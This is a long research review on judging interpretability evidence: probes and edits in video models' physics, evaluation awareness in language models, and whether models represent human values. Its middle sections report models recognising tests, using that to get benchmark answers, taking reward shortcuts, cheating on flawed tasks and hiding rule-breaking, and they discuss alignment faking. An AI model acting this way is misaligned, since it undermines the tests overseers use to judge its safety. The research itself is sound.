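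Pushing the activations towards "right" made the ball roll right in 45% of Wan's clips, 35% of CogVideoX's and 31% of Open-Sora's. Asking for this in the prompt worked in 30%, 2% and 4% of clips, respectively. Pushing the activations towards "left" never made the ball roll right, so the effect depends on the direction of the push, not just on disturbing the model.

The push does seem to cause damage, though. When the researchers pushed towards "left", which should have changed nothing, the tracking software still classified the ball as rolling left in 77% of Wan's clips but only 33% of Open-Sora's. In the rest, the motion had become vertical, ambiguous or impossible to track.

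It is also unclear what the push edits. It uses a separate vector for every position in the clip, and a probe trained on such activations can succeed by learning where the ball is in each frame. Pushing towards "right" may therefore work by placing the ball further right in each successive frame, without changing any representation of velocity. This would still edit a representation of the ball's path, but it wouldn't show that the model works out the path from a speed and a direction.

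Kneifl and colleagues managed to edit only rolling direction. Applying a single vector at every position either did nothing or ruined the video, and 200 clips were too few to train good position-by-position probes for the other quantities. So there is good evidence that gravity can be decoded from the model's internal state, but none that the model uses it.

Similar edits to encoders have a different limit, because an encoder produces no video in which the physics could change. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) pushes the activations of an encoder called VideoMAE towards "possible" or "impossible", which changes the predictions that researchers read from them.

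### Why another comparison favours encoders

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, published in the same month as Esmati and colleagues' study, apparently found the opposite ranking. They compared encoders with one family of generators, LTX-Video, on IntPhys 2 and on MVP, a set of nearly identical pairs in which one clip is possible and the other isn't. They used linear probes and also an attentive probe, a small transformer that can compare different moments in the clip. The best scores for five of their six models were:

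| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

V-JEPA comes first only on MVP with the attentive probe, while VideoMAE leads on IntPhys 2 with the same probe. With linear probes, which Esmati and colleagues used, LTX-Video is first on MVP and close to first on IntPhys 2. So the two studies mostly agree where their methods overlap, and the choice of probe explains much of the apparent conflict.

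More than half of the MVP pairs come from InfLevel, one of Esmati and colleagues' two sets, so the choice of clips explains less than one might expect. The scoring differs more. Punzo and colleagues count an MVP pair as correct only if the probe is right about both clips. On IntPhys 2, each scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and both possible clips must score higher than both impossible ones. Random scores would meet this condition one time in six, so 50% is a much better result on IntPhys 2 than in Esmati and colleagues' test. Punzo and colleagues also report each model's best layer instead of an average, give the models 16 frames instead of 81 or more, and include neither Wan nor CogVideoX.

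A powerful probe might compute the answer itself rather than find it in the model's internal state, but Punzo and colleagues' controls make this less likely. When they trained the attentive probe on random labels, its MVP scores fell to between 9% and 17%. When they shuffled the frames, LTX-Video's score fell by 49 points, so the order of events mattered. But on IntPhys 2, shuffling made no difference to the attentive probe on one encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, so that probe was apparently using something other than the order of events.

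Ghorbani describes a 2025 study by Garrido and colleagues that tested encoders without a trained probe. It measured each model's prediction errors, assuming that impossible events should be harder to predict. Models that predict hidden content in a learned feature space showed this effect on IntPhys and similar tests, while models that predict pixels stayed closer to chance. This is better evidence than a probe score that a model uses physical information, because the errors come from the model's own predictions. But the study tested models trained to predict, so the result doesn't carry over to a generator whose internal states merely allow possible and impossible events to be told apart.

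### Whether the output already contains the information

Esmati and colleagues' title says that video models "know more than they show". To test a claim like that, researchers need a fair measure of what a model shows partway through generation. A diffusion model provides one at every step, because its latest output implies an estimate of the finished clip:

estimated clean latent = Z(t) + (1 − t) · v(Z(t), t)

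The network computes v from its activations, so the activations and the noisy input together always contain at least as much information as the estimate. In this sense, the claim that a model "knows more than it shows" is true but uninteresting. Ghorbani asked whether the activations improve a prediction that already makes good use of the estimate.

The models in this test generate human movement as joint positions, not as video, so software can calculate the body's balance and fall rate exactly. Ghorbani also recorded activations while the models produced their own motions, which avoids the mismatch between processing a motion and producing one.

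After a fifth of the denoising steps, a linear probe on one model's activations predicted the balance of the finished motion with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for a linear probe on the estimate. When Ghorbani tuned flexible readouts for both, the readout from the estimate reached 0.89, and adding the activations improved it by 0.00. The same procedure detected a very small artificial signal that Ghorbani had planted in the activations, so it would probably have found hidden knowledge if the activations contained any.

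The exception was how fast a jumping body falls, where the activations raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43. The gain shrank to 0.04 after two fifths of the steps and to at most 0.02 after three fifths, as the information appeared in the estimate.

As far as these studies report, nobody has yet published the same test for a video model, and Ghorbani names it as the natural next step. The result for human movement still makes it weaker evidence of hidden knowledge when a probe beats a simple readout of the output. Ghorbani had set out to find such knowledge, but the probe's advantage came mostly from a poor baseline.

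### Four explanations for the gap

Suppose an assessor records a video model's activations while it generates a video of a ball moving with the wrong acceleration, and a probe can still decode the requested gravity from those activations. There are at least four possible explanations, and they could all be true at once.

The model may have the information without using it to generate motion. The editing experiment is evidence against this explanation for rolling direction, but the explanation is still possible for gravity. The earlier improvement in falls after fine-tuning on 100 clips fits this explanation quite well.

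The model may represent positions, speeds and forces but not the law that connects them. Kneifl and colleagues say that their probes read states and don't test whether a law holds between them. Joseph and colleagues found a related separation in encoders, where the directions that encode motion are nearly at right angles to those that distinguish possible from impossible events. A classical physics engine would use the same variables to represent motion and to determine whether an event is possible. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) changed the mass of a barrel, which should have altered where it settled, but the generated motion hardly changed.

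The model may also start with a plausible motion and lose it while generating the video. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, studied how the small Wan model generates a bouncing basketball. In the first five of 50 denoising steps, each frame has several candidate positions for the ball, and the model gradually settles on one. If an implausible position in a few frames becomes stable first, it can suppress better positions in neighbouring frames, because attention in this model weakens with distance across the picture. Reducing that weakening improved the physics of the generated videos, even without further training. In this account, the model loses the plausible motion long before it adds fine detail. However, most of the detailed analysis concerns a single prompt.

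Finally, the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the physical quantity. In Kneifl and colleagues' scenes, heavier balls are always larger, so a probe for momentum can rely partly on size. Open-Sora's poor scores in new scenes may reflect the same problem.

Each pair of explanations makes different predictions about some experiment:

| Explanations | Experiment | How the results would differ |
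|---|---|---|
| Unused information or a correlate | Probe new clips in which gravity varies independently of its usual companions, then edit along the probe's direction | A probe that read a correlate fails on the new clips. If the information is unused, the probe succeeds but the edit has no effect |
| Missing law or a correlate | Probe speed and position while the model generates faulty clips | If the law is missing, the readings match the faulty motion. If the probe reads a correlate, they often don't |
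| Later loss or a correlate | Measure the fall in the model's estimate of the finished clip at every step | If the motion is lost later, an early estimate falls correctly. If the probe reads a correlate, the estimate may never do so |
| Unused information or a missing law | Raise the internal value of gravity | If the value is unused, the motion stays the same. If the law is missing, the motion changes but doesn't follow ½gt² |
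| Unused information or later loss | Make the same edit once, then repeat it at every step | If the effect is lost later, repeating the edit preserves it. If the value is unused, neither edit has an effect |
| Missing law or later loss | Correct the competition between positions without retraining, then run a gravity sweep | If the model has the law, its output starts to follow the requests. If not, the falls may look steadier but still ignore them |

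Three of these experiments require an edit to gravity that nobody has managed yet. The others need no new technique. Measuring the model's estimate at every step is probably the best place to start, because it requires no probe and shows when the motion goes wrong.

Until someone runs these tests, a badly generated fall is weak evidence that a model has no representation of gravity, because three of the four explanations allow it to have one. A high probe score is also weak evidence that a representation works. Probes on Open-Sora predicted a rolling ball's speed with an R² of 0.91 but mostly failed when the floor changed. An assessor can reasonably report that Wan and CogVideoX encode the speed and direction of simple objects in a form that carries over to new scenes, and that editing the encoded direction can change the motion. For gravity, the assessor can report only that a probe can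 decode it in the kind of scene the probe was trained on.

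## Judging claims that a model knows its own situation

Suppose a chatbot is sorting a company's files, comes across a strangely convenient chance to break a rule, and writes "this looks like a test". A person who wrote that would have noticed something about their own situation. There are at least three explanations of why a model might write it:

1. The model represents the fact that it is being tested.
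2. It reacts to the format of test prompts, such as lettered answer options or a suspiciously neat story.
3. It continues text of a kind it has seen. Its training data probably include articles about AI tests, and perhaps transcripts in which earlier models made the same remark.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to act on that knowledge. Evaluation awareness is the part that involves recognising a test. This recognition may appear in the model's output or only in its activations. Companies base release decisions partly on behavioural tests, which are a poor guide if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises one.

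Different explanations for a model's remark that it is being tested predict different things. If the model reacts to format, an ordinary request rewritten as a quiz question should prompt the same remark. If it continues familiar text, the remark should appear where such remarks usually appear and may have little to do with the model's other choices. If the model represents being tested, one internal state should respond to many different signs of a test and also affect what the model does next.

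Real users rarely send four-option chemistry questions, so that format is good evidence of a test, and a person would use it too. Relying on format is a shortcut only if the model has no other basis for its judgment. The claim that a model knows it is being tested also has to be about the model itself. A model that reads a newspaper article about school exams presumably has activations related to testing, but it need not represent itself as taking an exam.

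### Asking the model

In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which includes tasks where a model must tell tests from deployment, meaning ordinary use after release. One part has 400 prompts, half of each kind. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, had 11 open models classify these prompts. Ten were right between 47% and 62% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 scored 77%, while the largest scored 51%. It would be strange if the smallest model in a family knew its own situation best, so the 77% may reflect a quirk in how that model answers.

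Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the dataset. They couldn't complete its questions from the opening words, and the questions were less predictable to them than similar ones, so memorisation is unlikely. As Manek notes, these results don't rule out broad exposure to writing about AI evaluation, which the third explanation requires.

A further problem with asking a model about its own state is that conversation alone can't distinguish introspection from plausible invention, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out. The researchers therefore planted known concepts in a model's activations and checked whether the model reported them, which it sometimes did. Because the concepts were known, the model's reports could be checked against them. When a model says that it suspects a test, there is usually no planted state to compare the answer with.

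### Separating the format of a test from its context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied a crossed design to probes for evaluation awareness. Researchers usually train such probes on published test questions and casual requests from real users, so format and context always go together. Devbunova had another model rewrite the user requests as benchmark questions, and added a set of casual prompts to stand in for conversational tests. The probes read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. One had the usual training, and the other trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as a test:

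| Prompts | Usual training | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in casual form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output tracked the format of the requests almost perfectly. Changing their tone, by rewriting them in formal academic language without a benchmark template, had practically no effect. So a high score from such a probe on ordinary data is very weak evidence that the model represents that it is being tested.

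Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned the underlying context seems too generous. The casual "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and a model given only such a line has hardly any reason to suspect a test. A probe that labels all of them as tests has probably learned to recognise something else, such as their source or their length, since they were shorter than the other prompts. The same probe labelled all 920 prompts from two well-known sets of harmful requests as ordinary use, although researchers use those sets for testing.

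Confusion in a probe's results doesn't show that the model itself is confused. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked 37 open models directly whether each of 500 chat transcripts came from a test. Of these models, 24 beat chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714. People had scored 0.819 in an earlier study, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older closed model, had scored 0.789. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family and mattered more than model size.

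This task is only indirectly about a model's own situation. The people who scored 0.819 and the models both judged conversations they weren't taking part in, so a good score shows that a model can recognize a test.

On Devbunova's crossed prompts, most of that skill disappeared. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.644 to 0.491. When prompts had the benchmark format, these models were right on more than 90% of the real tests and almost none of the rewritten user requests. The best score on the crossed prompts, 0.622, came from a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters. Models that small had been near chance on the transcripts, so this one was probably not the most aware of the group.

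The crossed scores probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Some of the casual "tests" contain no sign of a test, so even a perfect reader couldn't score 1. The errors on reformatted user requests are more informative, although a model that called them tests was making a reasonable guess.

### Telling the model that it is being tested

An assessor can tell a model that it is being tested, rather than wait for it to notice, and see what changes. Nayan and colleagues did this with 200 harmful requests and 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, but with only 13.2% when told in an added sentence that a grader would assess the response. By itself, this looks like a model behaving better because it expects a test.

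But compliance also fell, to 12.2%, when the researchers added a sentence saying that the situation was real. If the models had become more careful because they thought the request was a test, the two sentences should have had opposite effects. A simpler explanation is that both made the request sound serious. An experiment that announces a test therefore needs a matching condition that denies one. These results are averages, though, and individual models may have responded for different reasons.

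Across models, only one of the 15 pairs among the study's six measures of evaluation awareness was significantly correlated. If each model had an overall level of evaluation awareness, models that scored high on one measure should tend to score high on the others. Skill at classifying transcripts was unrelated to performance on the crossed prompts (correlation of −0.18) and to how well a probe could read the distinction from activations (−0.11). Most models scored close to chance on the crossed prompts, which left little real variation to correlate, but the results still count against summarizing a model's evaluation awareness in one number.

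Among the models tested, those better at recognising tests changed their compliance less when the framing changed, and this was the only clear link (−0.79). It held after the researchers controlled for model size, and when they looked only at instruction-tuned models.

### What probes and edits add

When Nayan and colleagues added text to the prompts, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2's accuracy on the 2024 dataset fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. A probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the added text destroyed the model's answers but left its internal representation intact.

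Both halves of this claim are open to doubt. Two of the three additions stated that the assistant was "undergoing testing". With the shorter of these two, the model's accuracy rose by 27.5 points on test prompts and fell by 57 on deployment prompts. So the model had mostly switched to answering "test", in line with the added sentence. The scoring counted this as failure because the labels stayed the same.

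The probe's score needs a floor. The additions came before or after the question and left its wording in place, so a classifier that reads only the words might also do very well. The normalised score would depend almost entirely on that classifier:

- with a text-only floor of 0.60, U = (0.983 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.96
- with a text-only floor of 0.98, U = (0.983 − 0.98) / (1 − 0.98) = 0.15

These floors are invented, but weak evidence suggests the true one is high: a probe built from a separate set of prompts scored only 0.707 on this model and dataset. Much of the 0.98 may therefore come from peculiarities of the 400 questions. On the crossed prompts, similar probes on ten Gemma models scored between 0.63 and 0.75, which is only modestly better than chance given that the researchers picked the best layer for each model.

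Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. Nayan and colleagues took the difference between activations on test-like and deployment-like prompts and added it to three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at once. The model's AUROC on the transcripts fell by 0.123, compared with 0.009 for a random vector of the same size. On the 2024 dataset, the steered model labelled every deployment prompt a test. The share of harmful requests that succeeded changed by 7.5 percentage points, or 15 requests out of 200.

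This is the best evidence in the study that a model uses the information, because one vector affected three different tasks and random vectors didn't. Surprisingly, in the last task, steering the model towards "test" made it comply with *more* harmful requests, and steering it towards "deployment" made it comply with fewer. A model that behaved better when it thought it was being tested would do the reverse. Steering at a single layer had almost no effect on three other models.

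Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models represent with what they write. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as whether the model is talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probe separated new test prompts from real user prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Another model graded the outputs for stated awareness from 0 to 3, and at least 93.9% of each model's outputs got a 0.

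For individual prompts, the probe score hardly predicted the grade. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction. This is partly because all the prompts in the comparison came from one honesty test and nearly all the grades were 0, which left little variation in either measure.

Steering along the probe's direction raised the grades by up to 1.5 points for one Qwen model and 0.2 for the largest Olmo model. This is weaker evidence of awareness than it appears, because the direction comes from prompts that mention evaluators. Adding it may just make the model more likely to talk about evaluation, much as boosting one feature made Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge.

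Heidari and colleagues also followed the Olmo models through training. They could already detect the distinction between tests and ordinary use before any chat training, when the models had learned only to continue text. Further training strengthened it. The distinction therefore doesn't have to begin as knowledge about the model's own situation.

### Unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Those models are all small or medium-sized. The most detailed evidence about a leading model of early 2026 comes from Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to turn activations into readable text. The researchers trained two further copies of the model, one to write a short description of an activation vector and the other to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training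 rewards accurate rebuilding. It doesn't directly reward true descriptions, but a description that captures what the vector encodes should make the vector easier to rebuild.

One of Anthropic's safety tests measures whether Claude Opus 4.6 will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript the model declined, and nothing in its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test. But the description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

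To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description mentioned being in a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never stated any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The rate on real conversations with Claude was under 1%.

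Nobody can observe what the model "really" took its situation to be, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved as it should under three changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Real use instead of a test | Lower rates, including 2 of 50 internal coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from test awareness | Higher or lower rates, respectively, on all six evaluations tried |
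| Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic | Equal or lower rates on all 11 evaluations, with several differences too small to distinguish from noise |

The agreement is encouraging, but each check is limited. Steering adds a test-related vector to the activations, so a method that reads activations should report it. This shows that the method can detect such a state when it is present, but not that the state is present in unsteered transcripts. The realistic rewrites removed lettered options and other signs of a benchmark, so a model that only reacted to format would give the same result. The two flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so flagging them confused testing as a topic with being tested.

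The scoring rule is also lenient, because a single mention is enough for a transcript to count as aware. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). The researchers found that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, but the rule doesn't require repetition. On SWE-bench, one description counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognise the format of a famous benchmark without concluding that someone is testing it. The example from the blackmail test is much closer to the claim at issue.

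The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model's written response showed, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend comparing rates between tests or conditions rather than reading 20% as a degree of belief. The descriptions also sometimes contain invented details, such as phrases that aren't in the text, so their claims about the model's suspicions may be wrong too.

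One experiment goes further by editing the state that the descriptions report. A user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even ones. The model almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. The researchers took the descriptions from one token of that code, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted the change into a vector and added it to the activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. This is good evidence that the model uses information about how its answer will be scored, although it comes from a toy case and the researchers call the behaviour brittle.

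### Whether recognising a test changes what the model does

Sometimes behaviour is enough to show that a model knows its own situation, without any access to activations. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model, during a test of finding obscure information on the web, recognised which test it was taking and used that to get the answers. A habit of remarking on tests wouldn't produce that, so at least in those cases, the model must have used the information that it was taking that particular test.

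Most effects on behaviour are less obvious. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the technical report it published with the model in November 2026, describes an automated audit. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect a state to a concrete choice. For evaluation awareness, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models.

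These figures appear in a critical post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post credits the company with measuring awareness, but rightly objects that the system card contains little or nothing about the direction or size of its effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 2% of transcripts, none of them among the 43%. If awareness prevented misconduct in every one of the 43%, the model would misbehave in 45% of such situations when it didn't suspect a test. If awareness only changed how the model worded its answers, the figure would still be 2%. The 43% figure is compatible with both possibilities, and it comes from a judge's reading of the internal evidence, not from editing out the awareness and recording what the model then did.

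*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside test of Claude Fable 5.2, which according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

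The author calls the result very tentative, after only a couple of days' work. Cost limited the comparison to one environment and one added line, chosen because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. The environment was obvious and unlike ordinary tasks. After a reader's comment, the author withdrew the original title, which had called the model paranoid. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a standard programming task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap. This is consistent with the model behaving better when it recognises a trap, though a single task isn't enough to establish that.

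Even taken at face value, the drop from 34% to 7% shows only that the model responds to being *told* about a test, not how often it would recognise one unaided. If anything, the 34% suggests that the model often either didn't recognise this test or recognised it and didn't act on that.

The line also said what the test measured, which may matter more than announcing the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents working on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. In their experiment at OpenAI, saying only that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the test's correct objective and stating an incorrect one moved performance substantially in opposite directions.

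They also compared tests with real use and found that all six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly can therefore look less safe than it is, though the usual worry is that a model which recognises a test will look safer. So an assessor who knows only that a model is aware of being tested can't tell which way to correct the result.

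Researchers can also intervene by editing a model's written reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment on covert behaviour, meaning rule-breaking that a model conceals. Removing statements of test awareness from the model's reasoning made covert behaviour more common, and inserting such statements from another transcript made it less common. So the remark "this looks like a test" can affect the model's later behaviour even if the model first produced it by imitation. The speaker notes that removing the visible statements may leave other traces of awareness.

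### What each kind of evidence supports

An assessor can match the wording of a conclusion to the evidence behind it:

| Evidence | The most an assessor should report |
|---|---|
| The model remarks that it is in a test | It produces such remarks in this setting |
| It tells test transcripts from real ones | It knows what typical tests look like |
| It still does so when format and context are crossed | Its judgment doesn't depend on that format alone |
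| A probe beats a text-only baseline on new kinds of test | Its activations carry information about the context |
| An edit changes its choices as predicted, and random edits don't | It uses that information for those choices |
| Its behaviour changes when a line announces a test, but not when a similar line doesn't | It responds to the announcement |

No open model discussed here has clearly passed all of these checks. The evidence supports the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognises a test and uses that knowledge. How often it does this without saying so is much less certain, because the rates depend on a lenient scoring rule.

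It is tempting to treat a transcript with no remark about testing as one in which the model suspected nothing. Bayes' rule shows why that is a mistake. Suppose a model that recognises a test says so 6% of the time, roughly the highest rate of even ambiguous remarks in Heidari and colleagues' six models, and that a model which doesn't recognise it makes the same remark 1% of the time by imitation. The likelihood ratios are then

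remark: 0.06 / 0.01 = 6

silence: 0.94 / 0.99 ≈ 0.95

An assessor who puts the chance that a model recognises a test at 50% should raise it to about 86% if the model remarks on the test, but lower it only to 49% if the model says nothing. Silence would be informative only if the model nearly always spoke up when it recognised a test. But on seven of Anthropic's evaluations, the descriptions suggested some awareness although the model never stated any. Remarks can also become rarer for reasons unrelated to awareness. If training discouraged models from mentioning tests, their transcripts would look more natural even though they recognised just as many tests as before.

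## Judging claims that a model represents human values

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a friend's fraud will probably get a sensible answer. The chatbot weighs loyalty against the harm to the victims, asks how certain the user is, and perhaps suggests talking to the friend first. When GPT-4 began giving answers like this in 2023, people who work on alignment agreed that it wrote well about morality, but disagreed about what this showed and whether it was good news.

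In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) treated language models' apparent grasp of human values as fairly good news. The post was addressed to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who have long argued that advanced AI will be extremely hard to align. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had illustrated the difficulty with a genie who is asked to move your mother further from the centre of a burning building. The genie throws her out of the building, because the wish didn't mention that you want her alive and unhurt. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse enchanting a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom keeps pouring water until the room floods.

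Barnett takes these stories to be about the value identification problem, which is the problem of writing down a function that rates outcomes roughly as a person would. The argument then goes:

1. MIRI's researchers presented this as a hard problem in its own right, separate from the problem of making an AI pursue what the function rates highly.
2. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and anyone can ask it to.
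3. So people could soon use a model's answers as an adequate "human value function", and this part of alignment is easier than it looked.

A usable function requires more than understanding, because an AI might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4, by contrast, gives its ratings on request. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand them.

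### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied that predicting what people approve of had never seemed like the hard part, and that any superintelligence could do it. In his view, wishes are complicated, and the difficulty is getting all of that complexity into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which the machine might use but which don't solve the problem that prevents anyone from building it. He conceded that MIRI hadn't expected a system like GPT-4.

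Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim he had explicitly disowned in the post. The old texts partly support both readings. Soares's 2016 paper on value learning says that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", which fits Barnett's reading. Its abstract also says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them, which fits Yudkowsky's.

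Soares also questioned whether GPT-4 had solved even the part that Barnett credited it with. He thought the hard part of specifying values is identifying things that remain good when a powerful system pursues them as far as it can, and that human-level answers to ethical dilemmas don't achieve this. Barnett replied that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people's ability to do this, and asked for a prediction of something that people could do but models still couldn't by about 2028. Soares predicted that a model trained on text from before 1990, if asked what superintelligent machines should do, wouldn't come up with the idea of defining their goal indirectly, for instance as whatever people would want after much more thought. He considered this test only loosely related to the ability in question.

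Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, gave a reason to expect that an AI would learn what humans value more easily than it would come to care about it. False beliefs tend to cause mistakes across many tasks, so training corrects them, but an AI with the wrong preferences can be just as good at astrophysics as one with the right preferences. A commenter objected that developers can penalise bad behaviour in training as heavily as false statements. Bensinger answered that an AI with an unrelated goal, such as calculating digits of pi, might believe that acting as its developers wish is the best way to reach that goal. Training would reward this AI exactly as much as one with the intended goal.

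Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. The question is fair because "it doesn't care" is also a claim about a model's internals, and good behaviour is not evidence for that claim. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible that its training in good behaviour generalised, as one would expect with a person.

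The comparison with a person relies on background knowledge that assessors lack for models. Even a person can know what someone values without respecting it, as a competent con artist does with a victim.

### Four claims about values

"The model represents human values" can mean any of these:

1. Prediction: the model can say what people would judge right or wrong.
2. Representation: it has internal states for the things those judgements depend on, such as who gets hurt and who agreed to what, and uses them to reach its verdicts.
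3. Generality: it does this in unfamiliar cases too.
4. Motivation: the same considerations affect what the model itself does, including when nobody has asked for a moral opinion.

Good moral text from a model is direct evidence that the model can predict such text. It is weak evidence that the model represents human values, because training text contains a great deal of moral discussion and raters reward answers that sound considerate. It is evidence that such a representation generalizes only if the cases are new. It is weakest as evidence that the values motivate the model, because the advice usually concerns what somebody else should do. A model could use a representation of harm whenever it writes about ethics but not when it decides which file to delete.

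The word "values" is also ambiguous. It can mean what people say they value when asked, or what they would endorse after learning more and reflecting for a long time. One commenter thought that Barnett and MIRI were partly talking past each other because of this ambiguity. A chatbot's answers, like a random stranger's, are evidence about values in the first sense.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues explain in *Discerning What Matters* (2025) why prediction falls short of moral reasoning. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so nobody would call it good at arithmetic. They also describe a 2022 study in which language models beat people on ethics datasets, but researchers could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

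*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between performance and competence to morality. Moral performance is producing acceptable moral answers, and moral competence is producing them by responding to the morally relevant reasons. The paper's "facsimile problem" is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Two further problems make the imitation hard to detect: moral decisions depend on many considerations whose importance changes with context, and people around the world disagree about them. As a result, an assessor often can't identify a single right answer.

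The roadmap recommends combining adversarial tests with confirmatory ones. In the case of the friend's fraud, an adversarial test might keep the wording but add that the "victims" are actors who agreed to take part in a training exercise. A model that still weighs loyalty against their losses is responding to the case's surface features. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the roadmap's co-authors works, gives organ transplant allocation as a use for which plausible-sounding advice wouldn't be enough. Competence matters there because it is a reason to expect good answers in cases that nobody has tested.

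### Finding the features that matter

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, worry that existing evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgements on carefully prepared cases. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, from 2024, is an early example. A language model's moral evaluations got higher quality ratings than people's, but the model failed the other half of the test because readers could tell which evaluations came from a machine.

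The writer of a moral test case makes some of the moral judgments in advance by leaving out irrelevant details, choosing words like "steal" and "save", and ending with an explicit choice. Kilov and colleagues therefore ran two experiments. In the first, six language models and a group of lay people answered questions about 12 published cases. In the second, they answered the same questions about 12 new cases, rewritten to remove morally loaded words and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant details. In each experiment, nearly 600 assessors compared pairs of answers.

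The analysis gives each system a score β, with the lay answers at 0. The chance that an assessor prefers the system to the lay answer is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

For picking out the morally relevant features, the published scores convert as follows, where 50% is a tie:

| Model | Published cases | New, noisy cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
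| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
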